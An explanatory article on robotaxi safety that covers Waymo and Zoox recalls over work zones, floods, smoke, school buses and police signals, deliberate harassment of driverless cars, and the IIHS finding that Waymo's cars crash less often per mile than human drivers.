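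The November failures may have a different cause from those in the spring, but Waymo had trouble with closures before either. In April 2024, a Waymo car pulled over behind cones on a closed San Francisco on-ramp, and other drivers followed it in. Six Waymo cars got stuck, as The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes. The first car's only other route was the freeway, which Waymo at the time used only with a human driver. On Fail2Drive, too, policies that could pass a standard construction site failed when a sign or some cones were missing.

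The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. The 13 spring entries are therefore closer to three independent failures than to 13.

### Water, smoke and solid objects

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car off the road. Another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water on 4 April, according to Traffic Technology Today, but Waymo's chronology begins with the 20 April incident.

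Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. On the day of the incident, it applied an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast, flood-prone roads. This made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not teach them to stop for it. A month later, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

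Heavy smoke caused a detection failure in a car run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June, the empty car drove into smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox says that its software might not detect heavy smoke and respond to it. The company found no similar events in its records. It first kept its 105 cars away from active fires, then updated their software on 15 July.

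Waymo's earlier recalls involved more ordinary objects. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists three:

- **A towed vehicle.** Waymo recalled 444 cars in February 2024 after two collisions in Arizona. Both cars had hit the same pickup, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and Waymo updated it.
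- **A pole.** An empty car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, and Waymo recalled more than 670 cars. According to Waymo, the software had assigned too low a damage score to hitting the pole. The company corrected this and added the hard edge of the alley to its map.
- **Gates and chains.** Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 over 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. The software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers, and an update in late 2024 addressed this.

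In the flood and pole incidents, the car had detected the obstacle but responded badly, much as UniAD did in NeuroNCAP when it planned a path into vehicles it had detected. Better sensors alone would not have prevented either incident.

### School buses, police officers and a child

Robotaxis have sometimes failed to wait for school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring of the fleet. But according to NHTSA's opening letter, the agency began its investigation because of a media report about another Waymo car, which had passed in front of a stopped bus whose red lights were flashing.

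The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers only software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. If so, miles driven with older software could not have revealed it. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had failed, because most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

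Another recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would probably have remembered the signal. Acero exposed a similar weakness in openpilot by briefly hiding a bend in the road. In 2025, Zoox had to correct a related fault that could cause a stopped car to lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off, according to its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

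Emergency scenes combine several of these difficulties, such as unusual obstacles, blocked views and hand signals. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This estimate suggests that the car responded well to the emergency but, like the comparisons with NIEON, does not show whether a careful driver would have approached the school more slowly.

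### Bad driving and deliberate hostility

Most dangerous drivers that robotaxis meet are probably careless, not hostile. Waymo's first public-road safety study, released in 2020, covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver on board. Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 that simulations predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In nearly all 47, someone else made a mistake or broke a traffic rule.

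In one simulated contact, a driver swerved in front of the Waymo car and braked hard although the road ahead appeared clear. Waymo's researchers judged this consistent with an antagonistic motive. Such braking is a reasonable sign of hostility, though the driver might have braked for an animal or a missed turning that the car did not register.

By the end of 2018, police in Chandler, Arizona, had recorded at least 21 incidents in two years in which people harassed Waymo's test vans. People threw stones, someone slashed a tyre, and one Jeep forced vans off the road six times. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd there set fire to an empty Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Men have also stood in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco to harass the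 woman inside, who could not make it drive away.

In the cone and blocking incidents, the cars stopped and stayed stopped. This response protects a person in front of the car, but it makes a robotaxi easy to trap. Simulated adversaries mostly try to cause a collision and seldom test this weakness. A more useful test would also check whether the car backs away when it has room, finds another route or calls for help.

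Overreacting to other people can also be dangerous. Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 because its cars sometimes wrongly predicted a collision and braked needlessly hard, which could cause someone behind to hit them. NHTSA found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, each involving a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and that three caused injuries.

The federal crash reports cannot show how common hostility is. If someone brakes in front of a robotaxi out of spite and the car stops in time, there is no crash to report. When there is a crash, the best evidence of a motive is the written description, which companies can withhold entirely. In an April 2026 letter, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to end this practice and reduce partial redactions (IIHS, 2026).

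### The overall crash record

The institute has also made the most careful independent comparison of robotaxis with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Both the institute's summary and the paper's abstract give this figure, though some press accounts give 65%.

The researchers began with the crash reports robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then incidents that did not happen on a public road, did not involve the automation or were not really crashes. This left 736 crashes. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers often do not report real crashes. The researchers therefore read every description and judged whether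 a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles without a human driver.

64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

According to Smart Cities Dive, the human rate in the same places and years was 4.06. The 68% comes from 1 − 1.28 / 4.06.

With 64 crashes, and taking the human rate as exact, the 95% range from chance alone puts Waymo's crash rate roughly 60% to 76% below the human rate. The judgements about which crashes to count are a larger source of doubt, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, its rate would still have been 37% below the human rate.

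The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. Overall, injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second reduction is probably smaller because a car has less control over the driver behind it. It still suggests that any needless braking by Waymo's cars does not cancel out the benefit of their other behaviour. Neither figure measures how often the cars dealt successfully with aggressive drivers, because the study counted crashes and not the conflicts that preceded them.

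### A good average and repeated failures

Waymo can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in situations that people handle easily. Suppose one such situation comes up once in a million miles, and robotaxis crash in 10% of these cases while human drivers crash in 0.1%. The robotaxis would be a hundred times as likely to crash in that situation, but this would add only 0.1 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's rate rose from 1.28 to 1.38 crashes per million miles, it would still be 66% lower than the human rate.

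The work-zone entries had even less effect on the average. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn incidents, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything does not raise a crash rate, however close it comes to the workers. The study also provides almost no evidence about driverless cars on freeways, because it ended in 2024 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025.

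The average is the right measure of whether replacing human drivers with these cars on the same streets would prevent crashes, but it is a poor guide to whether road crews are safe near them. California's order treats the two questions separately by keeping Waymo's cars off freeways while still allowing them on surface streets.

### Missing miles, near misses and test results

Incident counts need a measure of exposure. The number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per mile was falling. Mileage is only a rough measure of exposure to rare hazards. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week in spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The 13 work-zone entries happened over a little more than five weeks, or about one in every 200,000 trips, but most of those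 trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met in that time. Thirteen entries would be a failure rate of 10% if they met 130 closures and 0.1% if they met 13,000.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, but the institute found that its competitors do not. The institute therefore could not calculate a crash rate for Zoox, which had 10 crashes serious enough to count, or for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, which had 50. Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but without the miles driven, readers cannot compare its safety record with other companies'. In its letter to NHTSA, the institute asked for monthly mileage by location from every fleet and a single up-to-date record for each crash.

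Outsiders usually learn only how often robotaxis crash, and they don't see most near misses. Crash data leave out the times a robotaxi dodges a reckless driver, whether it responded well or reacted late and got lucky. Companies have sensor recordings of both kinds of near miss, and could use them to calculate how often the car met each kind of conflict, how much room it had left and how often it crashed.

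The recall filings also don't describe what happened in testing before the software went on the road. Waymo may never have simulated a ramp closure like those in Phoenix, or its cars may have passed such a test because the simulated closure was easier to recognise. The company might also have known of the weakness and considered failures rare enough to accept. The remedy would be new scenarios in the first case, a more realistic simulator in the second and a stricter standard for release in the third. Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing would not show which explanation is correct, because it covers only conflicts that other road users start.

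The recall over gates and chains is a rare case in which a company's knowledge of a fault became public. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024 after 22 incidents, several of them collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo responded that its own safety processes had already identified the problem and that updates were in progress, according to a filing quoted in NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Its cars continued to carry passengers while it worked on the repair. The update reached all the affected cars in late December 2024, and the recall followed in May 2025.
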